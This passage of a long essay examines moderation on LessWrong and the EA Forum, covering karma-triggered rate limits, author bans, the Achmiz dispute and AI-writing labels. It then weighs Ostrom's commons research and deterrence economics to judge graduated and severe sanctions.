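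LessWrong has since automated some of these limits, so that readers' votes trigger them. It also lets authors ban individual users from commenting on their posts. Both tools save moderators work by handing part of their job to readers and authors, who may be less careful or less impartial.

### How votes turn into a limit

Arnold described the automatic limits in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) and updated the thresholds in January 2025. The limits depend on a user's total karma, their recent karma (the sum of other people's votes on their last 20 posts and comments), and the number of different people who have downvoted that recent work. Arnold added the count of downvoters so that one angry reader or a small clique could not trigger a restriction alone.

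Users with less than 5 total karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week, although LessWrong has also given the post limit as one a week. Anyone whose total is −1 or lower gets one comment a day and one post every two weeks, no matter how few people have downvoted them. Arnold compared this to a spam filter and apologised to the sincere newcomers it would catch.

Further limits on comments depend mainly on recent karma.

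| Recent karma | Minimum downvoters | Users covered | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | Total karma below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| −1 or less | 3 | All | 1 an hour |
| −5 or less | 4 | All | 1 a day |
| −15 or less | 4 | Total karma of 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| −30 or less, from the last month's work only | 5 | Total karma of −1 or less | 1 a week |

The strictest limit counts only contributions from the past month because a user who can comment only once a week would otherwise take far too long to recover. Users with 2,000 karma are exempt from the mildest limit because Arnold thought they were more likely to be deep in an obscure conversation that nobody was voting on. Most of these limits don't apply when users comment on their own posts, but the hourly one does because Arnold wanted people to slow down in heated arguments wherever they took place.

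Similar rules cover posts. Users with recent karma of −15 and four downvoters can post only once a week, and those with negative total karma can be limited to one post every four weeks. A single post that falls to −15 with four downvoters also triggers the weekly limit.

Arnold added a note that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, because the team had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid restricting the wrong people. But in his list, only the harshest limits carry that condition. About a year after the update, a user who had run into a limit found the rule on the site's moderation page, which limited users to three comments a day unless their last 20 contributions had a net score of at least 2. That wording makes no exception for users with positive total karma, so the list is probably closer to what the software does.

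### One quarrel in numbers

Suppose a user called Ana has 300 karma. The 14 oldest of her last 20 comments got no votes. The six newest got a total of 15 upvotes and 3 downvotes, each worth one point, so her recent karma is 12. The three downvotes came from different people.

Ana now argues with an author who has 25,000 karma and whose strong downvotes each take away 10 points. The author strongly downvotes her first reply. That reply also pushes an old comment with no votes out of her last 20, so her recent karma falls to 2, just enough to avoid every limit. A second strong downvote lowers it to −8. The author is her fourth downvoter, and the software limits her to one comment a day. She replies the next day and gets a third strong downvote, which lowers her recent karma to −18 and limits her to one comment every three days and one post a week.

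To recover, she needs to write comments that people like. If each new comment earns 2 points, she will need ten comments and about 12 days to return to a recent score of 2. If nobody votes on her new comments, her score will stay at −18 for the next eleven comments, which will take her more than a month to write. Her total karma of 270 protects her from the weekly limit. A user who began the same quarrel with 600 karma would have stayed at one comment a day.

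One person supplied 30 of the 33 points Ana lost. She may have deserved the downvotes, but her 15 upvotes suggest that other readers were glad to have her there. The rule requiring a minimum number of downvoters did not protect her, because three people had each downvoted something else she wrote.

### What the score gets wrong

After hitting a limit, a user named Bhauth described this problem in a list of sarcastic tips for commenters. Bhauth advised authors who get a stupid comment to strongly downvote it and move on, because doing this to a few replies can be enough to restrict the person who wrote them. Arnold agreed that the safeguard didn't work well. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when readers like most of what they write, and a single strong downvote can then trigger a limit. He looked through Bhauth's recent comments and thought the system probably shouldn't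 have limited Bhauth.

Arnold suggested a separate button for readers who think someone should comment less, so that an ordinary downvote would not count towards a limit. Bhauth doubted that people would use it objectively or read enough of a user's history to judge. Bhauth preferred to look back over a fixed number of votes, perhaps 400, instead of a fixed number of comments, and to give older votes less weight. Strong votes would also count only twice as much as ordinary ones, which would have helped Ana because her score depended heavily on one person's strong votes.

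Bhauth also complained that readers downvote correct technical claims they don't recognise. Agreement votes don't affect the limits, but Bhauth thought that people who see a comment with a poor agreement score then downvote it as well. Arnold called this a hard problem, since cranks also make technical-looking claims and he believed that having many of them around drives away people doing real work. This may be the system's most serious flaw for a research forum, because specialists are most useful when few readers share their knowledge, and readers without that knowledge are the least able to tell a specialist from a crank.

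Arnold's own account of voting points to another difficulty. He wrote that weak comments tend to get some upvotes if they support the forum's consensus and some downvotes if they oppose it, while good contrarian comments usually do very well. If he is right, the limits spare excellent dissenters but restrict mediocre ones, while leaving alone equally mediocre conformists who add about as much noise. He thought it reasonable for people to question this, but he basically trusted voters to identify what the site should have less of.

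Users can also game the score. Someone under a limit can write bland comments that attract no votes until their downvoted ones are no longer among their last 20. A moderator who noticed this decided to wait and see whether anyone tried it, but warned that the team could manually impose a harsher limit on anyone who did. One user told others about a limit in private messages, and some of them upvoted posts from years earlier. A moderator replied that this might count as voter fraud, which the team could punish with a ban. So the automatic system still depends on moderators' judgment when people try to get around it.

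It also depends on complaints. Bhauth reported getting the limit lifted by complaining, and joked that the system was self-correcting. Someone who complained less skilfully, or assumed the software was right, would presumably have had to wait.

Infrequent commenters had a different grievance. One had taken months to write 20 comments and thought it absurd for the site to tell them to slow down. Another commenter found the thresholds far too low and had become reluctant to strong-downvote anything except the worst spam and trolling. If many people react that way, the limits make votes less informative.

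### What the limits save

Before the change, moderators spent about 20 minutes a day reviewing work by new or downvoted users. Arnold said this added up and that he found it emotionally exhausting to keep deciding where to step in. The software removes many of these decisions and applies the same thresholds to strangers and friends.

The system also doesn't count past limits against a user. One user compared it favourably with forums that keep a permanent count of warnings, where anyone who stays long enough will collect enough of them for a ban. On LessWrong a person can return to normal by writing better comments. Arnold was considering having the software keep a record of past limits so that it would react faster the next time, but he didn't want this to lead to a ban.

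Nobody seems to have measured the other effects. One moderator believed the limits affected very few people but admitted that this needed checking. A participant in the same exchange thought rules affecting few users can still have "a lot of unmeasured chilling effects", though less easily when the penalty is mild. The penalty isn't always mild. One user had to wait seven days to comment again after criticising a long post and explaining why they had used AI to help write the criticism. They blamed a single hostile voter. A moderator found no sign of that, but was surprised by how quickly the limit had taken effect, thought it was "quite bad" for this to happen after only one exchange, and promised to discuss changing the numbers.

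A limit can also mislead readers. If Ana stops replying, they may conclude that she has no answer, when the software is blocking her from replying until Thursday. Arnold considered marking restricted users' comments with a small icon, but worried that it would feel like a scarlet letter. The team did add a setting that lets authors exempt their own posts, so restricted users can still talk freely with authors who want to hear from them.

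### The EA Forum copies the limits

In August 2025, Cheng announced that the EA Forum was replacing its few automatic limits with LessWrong's. More newcomers were posting a lot of poor AI-generated text, and the moderators hoped the limits would keep it from crowding out better work. Cheng planned to monitor how often users hit the limits and expected to adjust the thresholds.

Jason, the commenter who had objected to the handling of dstudioscode's ban, feared that people could use the limits to silence unpopular views. He first proposed that the forum consider the share of votes that were negative as well as the votes' weight, and restrict someone only if that share was about two-thirds or more. In Ana's quarrel, 6 of the 21 votes were downvotes, or 29 percent, so this rule would not have restricted her.

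Jason also wanted evidence of a pattern across several contributions, since otherwise decent people occasionally write something terrible. Users with low karma would get a prompt appeal to a moderator who did not presume the software was right, and the message announcing the limit would explain this. For users with a moderately good record, the software would only alert a moderator, who would decide whether to impose a limit. Jason reasoned that these users rarely start flooding a forum with machine-written text, so a sudden burst of downvotes more likely means they said something unpopular.

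These are sensible safeguards, and the last should have little downside because few established users ever reach the thresholds. Cheng promised to consider the suggestions once the team had more data.

### Deciding who wrote it

AI-generated text makes it harder to moderate without automation. When Arnold introduced the limits, before the surge of new material in 2025, moderators were looking over about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users. For much of the new material, moderators also have to decide who wrote it, as well as whether it is any good.

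In 2025, LessWrong told users not to write in the typical style of an AI assistant, but let them include AI text in labelled sections that readers could open or skip. The team later acknowledged that this had amounted to a ban on AI writing. It had enforced the ban fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against established users. The March 2026 policy requires authors to put AI output in special blocks labelled with the model's name. Authors may still use AI for research, transcription and light editing, but text that borrows an AI's wording no longer counts as their own. The team also lowered the score at which its detector automatically rejects a post.

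The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author should write "I was surprised by this result" only if they were surprised. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author shouldn't have to admit that a machine wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident.

The boundary created more work. One author dictated rough drafts, had an AI turn them into posts in the author's own style, and edited the results. The author feared the rule would have forced a misleading label onto several popular posts. A moderator answered that those posts looked fine, and that authors could ask the team to check a heavily edited post before publishing it. But the moderators did not want authors to judge this alone, because so many had wrongly believed they stood behind every word.

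Another user's experience somewhat supports that view. The user had written two-thirds of a long series from dictation cleaned up by an AI, and said the results were no worse than their usual writing. After rereading the transcripts, they found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had not been detailed enough for such complicated ideas.

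The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some conscientious authors announced trivial uses, while others put a reassuring disclaimer above AI text they had barely edited. On July 3, 2026, the moderators replaced these statements with automatic labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, now sorts posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that the labels will miss some AI text. Authors can see their label while drafting and dispute it by writing to the moderators.

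If LessWrong's detector wrongly flags a post, the author has to persuade a moderator before it can go up, whereas if the EA Forum's detector wrongly labels one, people can still read it and judge it for themselves. A false label is still a public accusation, as Vee's ban was, but it is much less damaging than a year's exclusion. One commenter thought the EA Forum was looking for the wrong thing altogether, because someone can adopt an AI's bad reasoning, put it in their own words and get no label.

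Detectors and automatic limits do little to protect an author who dreads a persistent critic whom readers like. The software restricts people whose recent comments score poorly, but part of Habryka's complaint was that readers kept upvoting Achmiz's questions.

### Many spaces on one site

Habryka announced that protection in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). Users with more than 100 karma could moderate the comments on their personal blog posts. Those with more than 2,000 could also moderate posts that the team had promoted to the front page. They could delete a comment or a whole thread, and ban someone from one post or from everything they published. The site would send the text of a deleted comment to its writer.

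Authors first had to choose a moderation style, which readers could see. "Easy Going" authors would delete only obvious spam and trolling, while "Norm Enforcing" authors would apply particular rules. "Reign of Terror" authors would delete anything they found annoying or counterproductive.

The moderators called the idea behind this an archipelago, a group of islands with their own rules. Authors could choose gentle brainstorming or ruthless criticism without leaving the site or losing its readers. Habryka hoped the cultures would compete. He also wanted the best authors to feel safe on LessWrong, and thought promotion to the front page shouldn't feel like a punishment. But the front page was supposed to reflect the views of the whole community, so the team set a higher threshold there.

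One critic suspected that the team had built the tools to please Yudkowsky, who wanted to be able to delete comments on his own work without a trace. Habryka acknowledged that this had been "definitely a big consideration". He added that even before discussing the new site with Yudkowsky, he had wanted authors to moderate their own spaces.

Achmiz objected mainly to secrecy. He thought that letting authors remove people without a visible trace was likely to end in disaster, and he asked for a public log of every deletion and ban. Habryka hadn't considered a log but liked the idea, and LessWrong now has one. When another user complained that few readers would ever look there, Achmiz suggested a flag on each affected post. Habryka thought people could instead consult the log when they suspected that something had gone wrong, as they would a set of accounts. The log also needs maintenance. Years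 later, a user noticed that much of it was no longer visible, and a staff member explained that a redesign had accidentally removed the buttons for loading more entries.

### Can authors choose their own critics?

Pace argued that authors sometimes have good reasons, which a moderator can't see, for keeping someone from replying to their posts. He believed that one occasional commenter had stolen a lot of money from another, who would understandably not want replies from that person. Having to argue such a case to a moderator might put people off writing at all. He said that Twitter users cope by blocking many others, and that no central team could rule on every case.

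Wei Dai doubted that authors could fairly use the power to delete comments and ban commenters, because they would be judging critics when they were most likely to be biased and would be tempted to silence "their harshest or most effective critics". Wei Dai had sometimes mistaken a criticism for a bad comment, then noticed that others had upvoted it, tried harder to understand it and changed their mind. An author who had already deleted the comment would never have seen those votes. Wei Dai therefore resolved never to ban anyone and to delete only obvious spam, and was wary of authors who trusted themselves to do more.

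One moderator answered that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which is more likely to improve the discussion than a reply buried in a thread. Wei Dai asked what authors would gain from a ban if it didn't discourage criticism or make it harder to find. Pace's preferences suggest that an author can benefit even if the criticism appears elsewhere. He didn't mind if people he found very unpleasant criticised his posts, as long as he didn't have to read what they wrote to talk with everybody else. But a separate post takes more work than a comment, people who read the original may never find it, and other critics may also keep quiet.

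To reduce that loss, Pace suggested showing critical posts prominently above the comments on the original, moving banned users' comments into a closed section at the bottom, or giving each author a budget for bans, with bans on high-karma users using up more of it. Another participant preferred an ignore button, which GreaterWrong already had, because it hides the critic only from the person who wants to avoid them. Pace thought it would feel strange to ignore one person in a group conversation while everyone else talked to them. The participant answered that comments on LessWrong already branch into separate threads. A user who had muted someone on the chat service Discord said it worked well enough.

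An ignore button protects readers better than a ban does. It does less for an author who worries, as Habryka did, that not replying will look like an admission.

Wei Dai also asked what the moderators would do about an author who banned their best critics. One moderator answered with hypothetical cases. If an author deleted decisive objections from three people, the critics could publish them together in a post that would probably earn more karma than the original, which seemed good enough to the moderator. If an author banned their only critic and the critic then left the site, the moderators might remove the author's power to ban and invite the critic back. If an author tried to exclude everyone who offended them, the moderators would probably step in after about five bans.

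These answers are reasonable, but authors and critics could not have known them in advance. Wei Dai pointed out that the team had published no such guidelines in seven years and that few people used the tool, so LessWrong was getting a lot of controversy for little benefit. Habryka thought the forum would be much better if more authors moderated their own posts. He said the team had held back to give the people who complained about moderation a chance, and as a result had done far more of the moderation itself. Neither had data on whether active moderation by authors led to better discussions.

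An author named Tsvi once banned Wei Dai without warning in the middle of an argument. Tsvi lifted the ban a day later and wrote a post about what had gone wrong, using his own behaviour as one of the examples. He said he had been angry and had assumed a ban was much like blocking someone on Twitter. He suggested that the site link to guidance beside the ban button and ask authors whether they had read it.

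A moderator who discussed the case found Tsvi's handling reasonable overall because of this follow-up, but thought Tsvi should have tried harder to talk with Wei Dai first, since Wei Dai was one of about 20 people able to contribute much on some of the topics Tsvi cared about. Wei Dai listed milder options, such as Tsvi saying he was annoyed and leaving the conversation. The ban lasted one day, but Wei Dai had little wish to talk with Tsvi afterward, so Tsvi may have lost one of his best readers for much longer.

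### Posts that set norms for everyone

Banning a critic from posts about yeast has little effect on other people's posts, but banning one from posts that propose rules for the whole forum has more. Arnold describes a conflict of the second kind, between Achmiz and Sabien, in *Moderation notes re* (2023). Sabien published his standards for rationalist discourse, and Achmiz commented on them. Davis then published a critical reply, and the argument continued there until Sabien said goodbye. Arnold assumed that Sabien banned Achmiz from his posts at that point.

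Achmiz had therefore been able to respond to the original proposal, and Davis's reply shows that critics can answer with posts of their own. But the ban kept Achmiz out of the discussion of *Killing Socrates*, where other members were judging a style of commenting without hearing from its best-known practitioner.

The archipelago model gives authors control over their own islands, so it does little to justify excluding people from a debate about the rules everywhere else. LessWrong could suspend author-level bans on any post that proposes norms for the whole site, or at least let each banned user leave one reply. The team already treats the front page as partly public, and there is more reason to treat a proposal that would bind everybody as public than an ordinary promoted essay. Authors might avoid writing about norms if they had to put up with their least favourite critics, but a cap on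 each person's comments would address most of that concern.

### Why bans by authors did not settle the Achmiz dispute

According to Habryka, author-level bans were one of the measures the moderators tried before removing Achmiz altogether. They encouraged authors to use the tool so that anyone who did not want to deal with him could opt out. Habryka says Achmiz responded by claiming that authors used it only in bad faith and deserved social punishment, which Achmiz disputes. By Habryka's account, neither a request to let authors moderate as they wished nor the 2023 limit stopped this for long. He concluded that authors could not freely use a tool that brought them public condemnation.

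He also considered a permanent notice on Achmiz's profile warning people about his long history of heckling questions. He rejected the idea because it would prolong the hostility and many people would see it as cruel.

Davis argues in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* that author-level bans were "a sufficient and less intrusive remedy". Davis considers them impartial because any eligible author can use them against anyone, and the moderators don't have to decide whose style is right. They also let people who disliked Achmiz's comments avoid them without taking them away from people who valued them. Davis also thinks the site-wide ban broke a promise, because the moderators had revived LessWrong as a common home for a scattered community and had proposed that different cultures live there side by side. Davis finds it hard to believe that Habryka still opposes central control of the forum's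 culture after removing someone whom individual authors could have excluded themselves.

This argument works well for established authors but less well for newcomers, who may be the most easily discouraged. Under the 2018 rules, they could not ban anyone until they had 100 karma, or 2,000 for a front-page post. They also would not know that Achmiz asked everybody such questions. A new author might decide to stop posting before learning enough to ban him.

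The two sides also disagree about whether people may criticise a ban. One moderator defined retribution as conduct that predictably makes an author feel that using the ban tool for any reason is illegitimate. On this view, a user can object to a particular ban as long as they make clear that they accept others. The moderator thought this was harder when complaining about one's own ban, and compared such complaints to protesting every time someone prefers not to invite you to a party. Wei Dai replied that a critic who has looked for a kinder explanation for a ban and found none should be free to tell people that the author is suppressing valuable criticism.

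Wei Dai's position matters because public criticism is one of the few checks on authors who abuse their power to ban. The log records that a ban took place, but somebody has to explain what was wrong with it. The moderators are right that authors won't use the tool if every ban leads to a public argument about their character. But the moderators could have asked Achmiz to record each ban once, link to the comments that led to it, and leave judgement of the author to others. Davis says Achmiz did nearly that in some of the disputed cases, though Habryka remembers it differently.

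Another option is a permanent version of the 2023 limit. A moderator described that limit at the time as a default that authors could change, either by banning him completely or by letting him comment freely. An author who did nothing would get a few of his questions but no long quarrel, and would not have to insult him by singling him out. Newcomers would have had this protection from their first post. Habryka noticed a brief improvement after the limit was imposed, which is modest evidence in its favour, but the moderators let it expire and never tried making it permanent. A permanent limit would not have stopped him from criticising authors' bans on his own page, which is what finally exhausted Habryka's patience.

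## What does the study of shared resources say about punishment?

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and grow if the offenses are repeated or more serious. LessWrong's moderators would have been using them if they had tightened Achmiz's limit each time he went back to his old habits. The best-known evidence for such penalties comes from pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, spent decades studying how people share such resources and received a Nobel prize in economics for this work in 2009.

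Economists use the term common-pool resources for shared resources that are large enough for many people to use at once. As Ostrom explains in *Reformulating the Commons*, whatever one person takes from such a resource is no longer there for the others. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Many scholars concluded that the users could not solve this problem themselves and that a government had to step in or divide the land into private property.

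Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies and analysed 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems in detail. Many groups had avoided ruin without outside help. The self-organised groups all had rules about who could use the resource, and they watched for violations and punished them. But the team found no example of the "grim trigger" that theorists often assumed, in which everybody stops cooperating for good after one violation.

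Ostrom first looked for particular rules that made communities succeed, but gave up because the rules varied so much from place to place. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she instead listed eight features that long-lived institutions had and failed ones lacked. She called them design principles, though she later thought "best practices" might have confused fewer readers.

### How commoners enforced their rules

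Four of the principles concern how a group makes and enforces its rules. The first is that most people affected by a rule can take part in changing it. They know the local conditions, and they are more likely to obey a rule they helped to write.

Ostrom also found that successful groups had monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users. Monitoring can take little effort. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes a Peruvian village where farmers irrigate one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water. It also compares two forests in Nepal with paid guards. The users of one forest hired, paid and supervised its guards. Local authorities paid the guards in the other forest, where the users had no such control and people were starting to cut too much timber.

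Under graduated sanctions, a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones. Someone who breaks a rule once may have misunderstood it or had a bad year, and a small fine shows them that others have noticed without turning them against the group. Larger fines are for people who would otherwise accept the small one and keep breaking the rule. Users also need a quick, cheap, local way to settle disputes, because honest people will disagree about what a rule means.

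One of Ostrom's cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. A rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it could fine offenders and keep half the money, which gave him an incentive to look for violations.

Some Dutch commons left more exact records of their fines. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) reprints several of their rules.

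| Common | Offence | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevorden, 1617 | Grazing unbranded animals | 1 daalder | 1 daalder, if still unbranded eight days later | Loss of the animals |
| Exel, 1621 | Keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers per extra sheep | 12 stuivers per extra sheep | An amount to be decided |
| Raalterwoold, 1806 | Collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden, and 12 each time after |

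In Exel, officials counted everybody's sheep on a fixed day in September, so a herder could work out beforehand whether he was breaking the rule and roughly what it would cost him. Raalterwoold also punished negligent monitors. Under a rule of 1704, the fine for grazing sheep or cutting turf on protected marshland was 2 goudgulden, and a sworn member who failed to report the offence had to pay four times as much.

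### Do the principles hold up?

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that tested Ostrom's principles. For 77 individual cases, they also recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. Many case studies lacked information on some of the principles, so the number of usable cases varies by principle.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
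|---|---|---|
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Quick, cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

All five differences are statistically significant, but the evidence is much stronger for accountable monitors than for graduated sanctions. About a third of the communities that had graduated sanctions failed anyway.

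The table doesn't prove that the principles caused the successes. A community whose members get on well may find it easier both to look after a forest and to run a fair system of fines. The condition of a forest can also affect how it is policed. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated.

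Two of the cases that Cox and colleagues discuss help explain the mixed results for graduated sanctions. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had such sanctions in their rules, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well. In a district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to negotiate agreement about water and made little use of penalties. The village that managed its water best also had the liveliest social life. Some critics conclude that people who trust each other don't need sanctions, and that sanctions can't replace trust.

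De Moor and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about graduated sanctions. They studied the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, many of which lasted for centuries. Only about 7 percent of sanctions were graduated in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and none in England. The Dutch commoners mostly used graduated sanctions against immediate threats to crops and livestock, such as broken fences or badly buried carcasses.

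Many rules had no penalty. Only 42 percent of the Dutch rules and 45 percent of the Spanish ones had one, compared with 79 percent in England, where the local manor's court made the rules. De Moor and colleagues think Dutch and Spanish commoners needed fewer threats because they took more part in governing themselves. That is plausible, though the three countries differed in many other ways. The archives contain only formal penalties. If neighbours usually gave a quiet warning before the first fine, punishment was more graduated in practice than the records show.

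### Punishment in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effects of talking and punishing, which usually occur together in villages. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared groups that could make agreements, groups that could punish, and groups that could do both. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. The safe investment paid 5 units per token. If the group put X tokens into the pool, it paid out 23X − 0.25X² in total, and each person received a share in proportion to their own tokens. The group's gain from using the pool was therefore:

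23X − 0.25X² − 5X = 18X − 0.25X²

The gain is largest, at 324, when the group puts in 36 tokens. But standard theory predicts that selfish players will put in 8 each, or 64 in total, which would shrink the gain to 128, about 40 percent of the maximum. Players who had 25 tokens each and could neither talk nor punish achieved only 21 percent.

In another version, players could pay a fee to fine someone else. They fined each other far more than the theory predicted. The gain rose to 37 percent of the maximum, but only 9 percent remained after subtracting the fees and fines, so the players would have been better off without the power to punish. Without fines, one discussion raised the gain to 55 percent, and repeated discussions raised it to 73 percent. Groups that talked once and then chose to have fines did best, with 93 percent, or 90 percent after costs. They hardly needed to fine anyone.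 These groups chose the fines themselves, however, so they may already have been unusually good at agreeing.

In a later experiment on shared resources, however, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, letting people punish each other did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also talk. Talking worked significantly better, and the groups that talked did not need punishment.

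Graduated sanctions have some direct support. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) compared them with strict sanctions in a laboratory game and found that graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. It found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when the group has chosen them.

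In a 2013 mathematical model, Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee found that graduated punishment is efficient when the people in a group differ from one another. Intuitively, if everybody reacted to penalties in the same way, a group could find one penalty that deters them all. In a mixed group, a mild penalty is enough for some people, and using a severe one on everybody would do a lot of needless harm. However, in a simulation in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions* by Zosh et al., agents who voted for representatives managed a commons fairly well without ever developing graduated punishment.

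Milder penalties may also be enough when people can vote on whether to have them. In *Institutional endogeneity and third-party punishment in social dilemmas*, Robalo (2019) let players vote on whether an outsider should be able to punish them. Players responded more strongly to punishment when they had chosen the system, so the outsider could get the same cooperation with lighter penalties. But these groups did not end up better off than groups that had the system imposed on them, because harsher penalties kept cooperation high there as well.

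Requiring people to agree on each punishment can reduce cooperation. In an experiment by van Miltenburg et al., people contributed most to a group project when any individual could punish, less when a majority had to agree, and least when the decision had to be unanimous. Groups that needed agreement often failed to reach it, so offenders went unpunished. But joint decisions prevent one person from punishing somebody whom everyone else values.

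### Punishing the people who contribute

That danger is common in some places. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or put into a group project, and every token put into the project paid each member 0.4 tokens.

If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. In half of the games, players could then pay to punish each other anonymously, and each token they spent cost the target three. If the three contributors each spend 4 tokens to punish the free rider, that player drops from 44 to 8. The contributors drop from 24 to 20, which is what they would have had if nobody had contributed. They gain from punishing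 only if it changes the free rider's behaviour in later rounds.

Each group played ten rounds, and in most cities free riders contributed more after being punished. But people in some cities also punished group members who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Athens and Muscat, where it was about as severe as the punishment of free riders. When punishment was allowed, cities' average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens, and were lower where antisocial punishment was more common.

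Revenge seems to be one cause. Across the whole sample, people punished cooperators more if they had been punished in the previous round. They couldn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms against acts like tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the power to punish benefits a group only if the group also has strong norms of cooperation.

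Forum users have a similar power in anonymous downvotes, which they can cast without giving anything up. A reader who resents a critic can downvote them in revenge without knowing who cast the earlier votes. Nobody can say how often this happens, because forums have no measure of what each person contributed. In the game, everyone could see who had put in 20 tokens. On LessWrong, members who valued Achmiz's questions thought he was contributing a lot, so they would see his ban as antisocial punishment. Others thought he was benefiting from other people's effort without contributing his share, and they would see the ban as the punishment of a free rider.

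### The case for severity

In his announcement, Habryka argued that moderators should punish an offence more harshly if it is harder to catch. The argument comes from the economics of crime, and goes back to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. Suppose a person gains G from an offence, has a probability p of being caught, and would then pay a penalty F. The penalty deters that person only if the expected loss exceeds the gain:

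p × F > G, which means F > G / p

If an offender gains 10 and has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter the offense. If the authorities caught every offender, any penalty above 10 would be enough. This trade-off makes severe penalties look attractive, because raising a fine usually costs less than catching more people.

Habryka applied this to aggression that a commenter can plausibly deny. He thought open aggression was worse for the forum in some ways but much easier to catch, so he wanted substantially larger penalties for the deniable kind.

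Becker's rule is a poor fit for forum comments. It was meant for offenders who are hard to catch, such as a thief who leaves no trace but is plainly guilty once the police find the stolen goods. A comment is public, so moderators can find it easily, but they struggle to establish whether the writer meant it as an attack. If they respond to that doubt with harsher penalties, they will punish most severely when they are most likely to be wrong.

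Adding mistakes to Becker's formula shows how this can discourage honest critics. Suppose a disguised insult is worth 10 more to its writer than a sincere question. Moderators punish one in five of these insults, but also mistake one sincere question in 20 for an insult. Switching to sincere questions therefore reduces the writer's risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, not to zero. To make switching worthwhile, the penalty must exceed:

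10 / (0.20 − 0.05) ≈ 67

At that level, every sincere question carries an expected penalty of about 3.3, and people who would gain less than that from asking will keep quiet. If the moderators learn to recognise two in five of the insults while making the same number of mistakes, a penalty of about 29 is enough, and the expected penalty for a sincere question falls to 1.4. Better detection reduces the chilling effect by allowing a lighter penalty, since heavier penalties discourage more sincere questions.

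Research on crime also favours certainty over severity. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the length of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences longer adds little deterrence. The evidence on speed is mixed. A probation programme in Hawaii that punished every violation with a quick, short jail stay greatly reduced drug use and arrests in its first trial. But when researchers tested the approach at four sites in other states, they found no significant drop in arrests overall.

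Persistent critics may be acting out of duty rather than weighing gains and losses. Achmiz evidently believed that his questions did the forum good, and a person who sees his conduct as a duty is hard to deter. A ban still stops him by removing him from the forum, so the difficulty of catching his offence is no reason to make the ban harsher. The ban could also deter other people, provided they can tell which comments would get them banned.

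Most forum members also care about more than their own gain. van der Weele (2012), in *The signaling power of sanctions in social dilemmas*, studied groups in which many people cooperate as long as others do. When these people share a norm of cooperation, an authority can set lower penalties than it would need among pure egoists. Moderators who start from Becker's rule may therefore be assuming that their members are more selfish than they really are.

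### A forum is not a pasture

Ostrom's principles concern resources that people can use up. Ideas are different, because any number of people can read a post without using it up. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, argues that online communities have two commons problems. Their equipment and their members' attention are limited, so they have to prevent overuse. They also need people to create and share things, which is easiest if everyone can take part. Restricting access helps prevent overuse but makes it harder to get contributions.

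A village that wrongly bans a herder from its pasture harms him but leaves more grass for his neighbours. Wrongly banning a critic from a forum also frees some of the other members' attention, but they lose comments that some of them wanted to read. Grimmelmann notes that excluding the heaviest users makes a community easier to run but also less productive and less open. Moderators therefore have more reason than a village does to try penalties that still let a person contribute something.

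Forum users also have gentler tools, because each reader controls their own attention. They can ignore a tiresome commenter, whereas a herder who ignores a neighbour's sheep still loses the grass they eat.

Boundaries are another weak point, because almost anybody can open a forum account, whereas villagers know who belongs to their village. Grimmelmann points out that a community that lets everyone in by default gives every newcomer at least one chance to misbehave. Graduated sanctions make this worse, because someone who returns under a new name gets the light penalty for a first offence again. They work best on established members, who have karma and a reputation to lose. Peter Kollock and Marc Smith found the same difficulty in 1996 when they applied Ostrom's principles to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups that almost anyone could join.

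Leaving a forum is also easier than leaving a village. A fisher who dislikes the local rules may have no other way to make a living, which gives him a strong reason to stay and argue. An author who dislikes the comments can publish elsewhere the same day, and a critic can start a blog, though his readers may not follow. A forum therefore has less time to increase penalties gradually before the people they protect leave.

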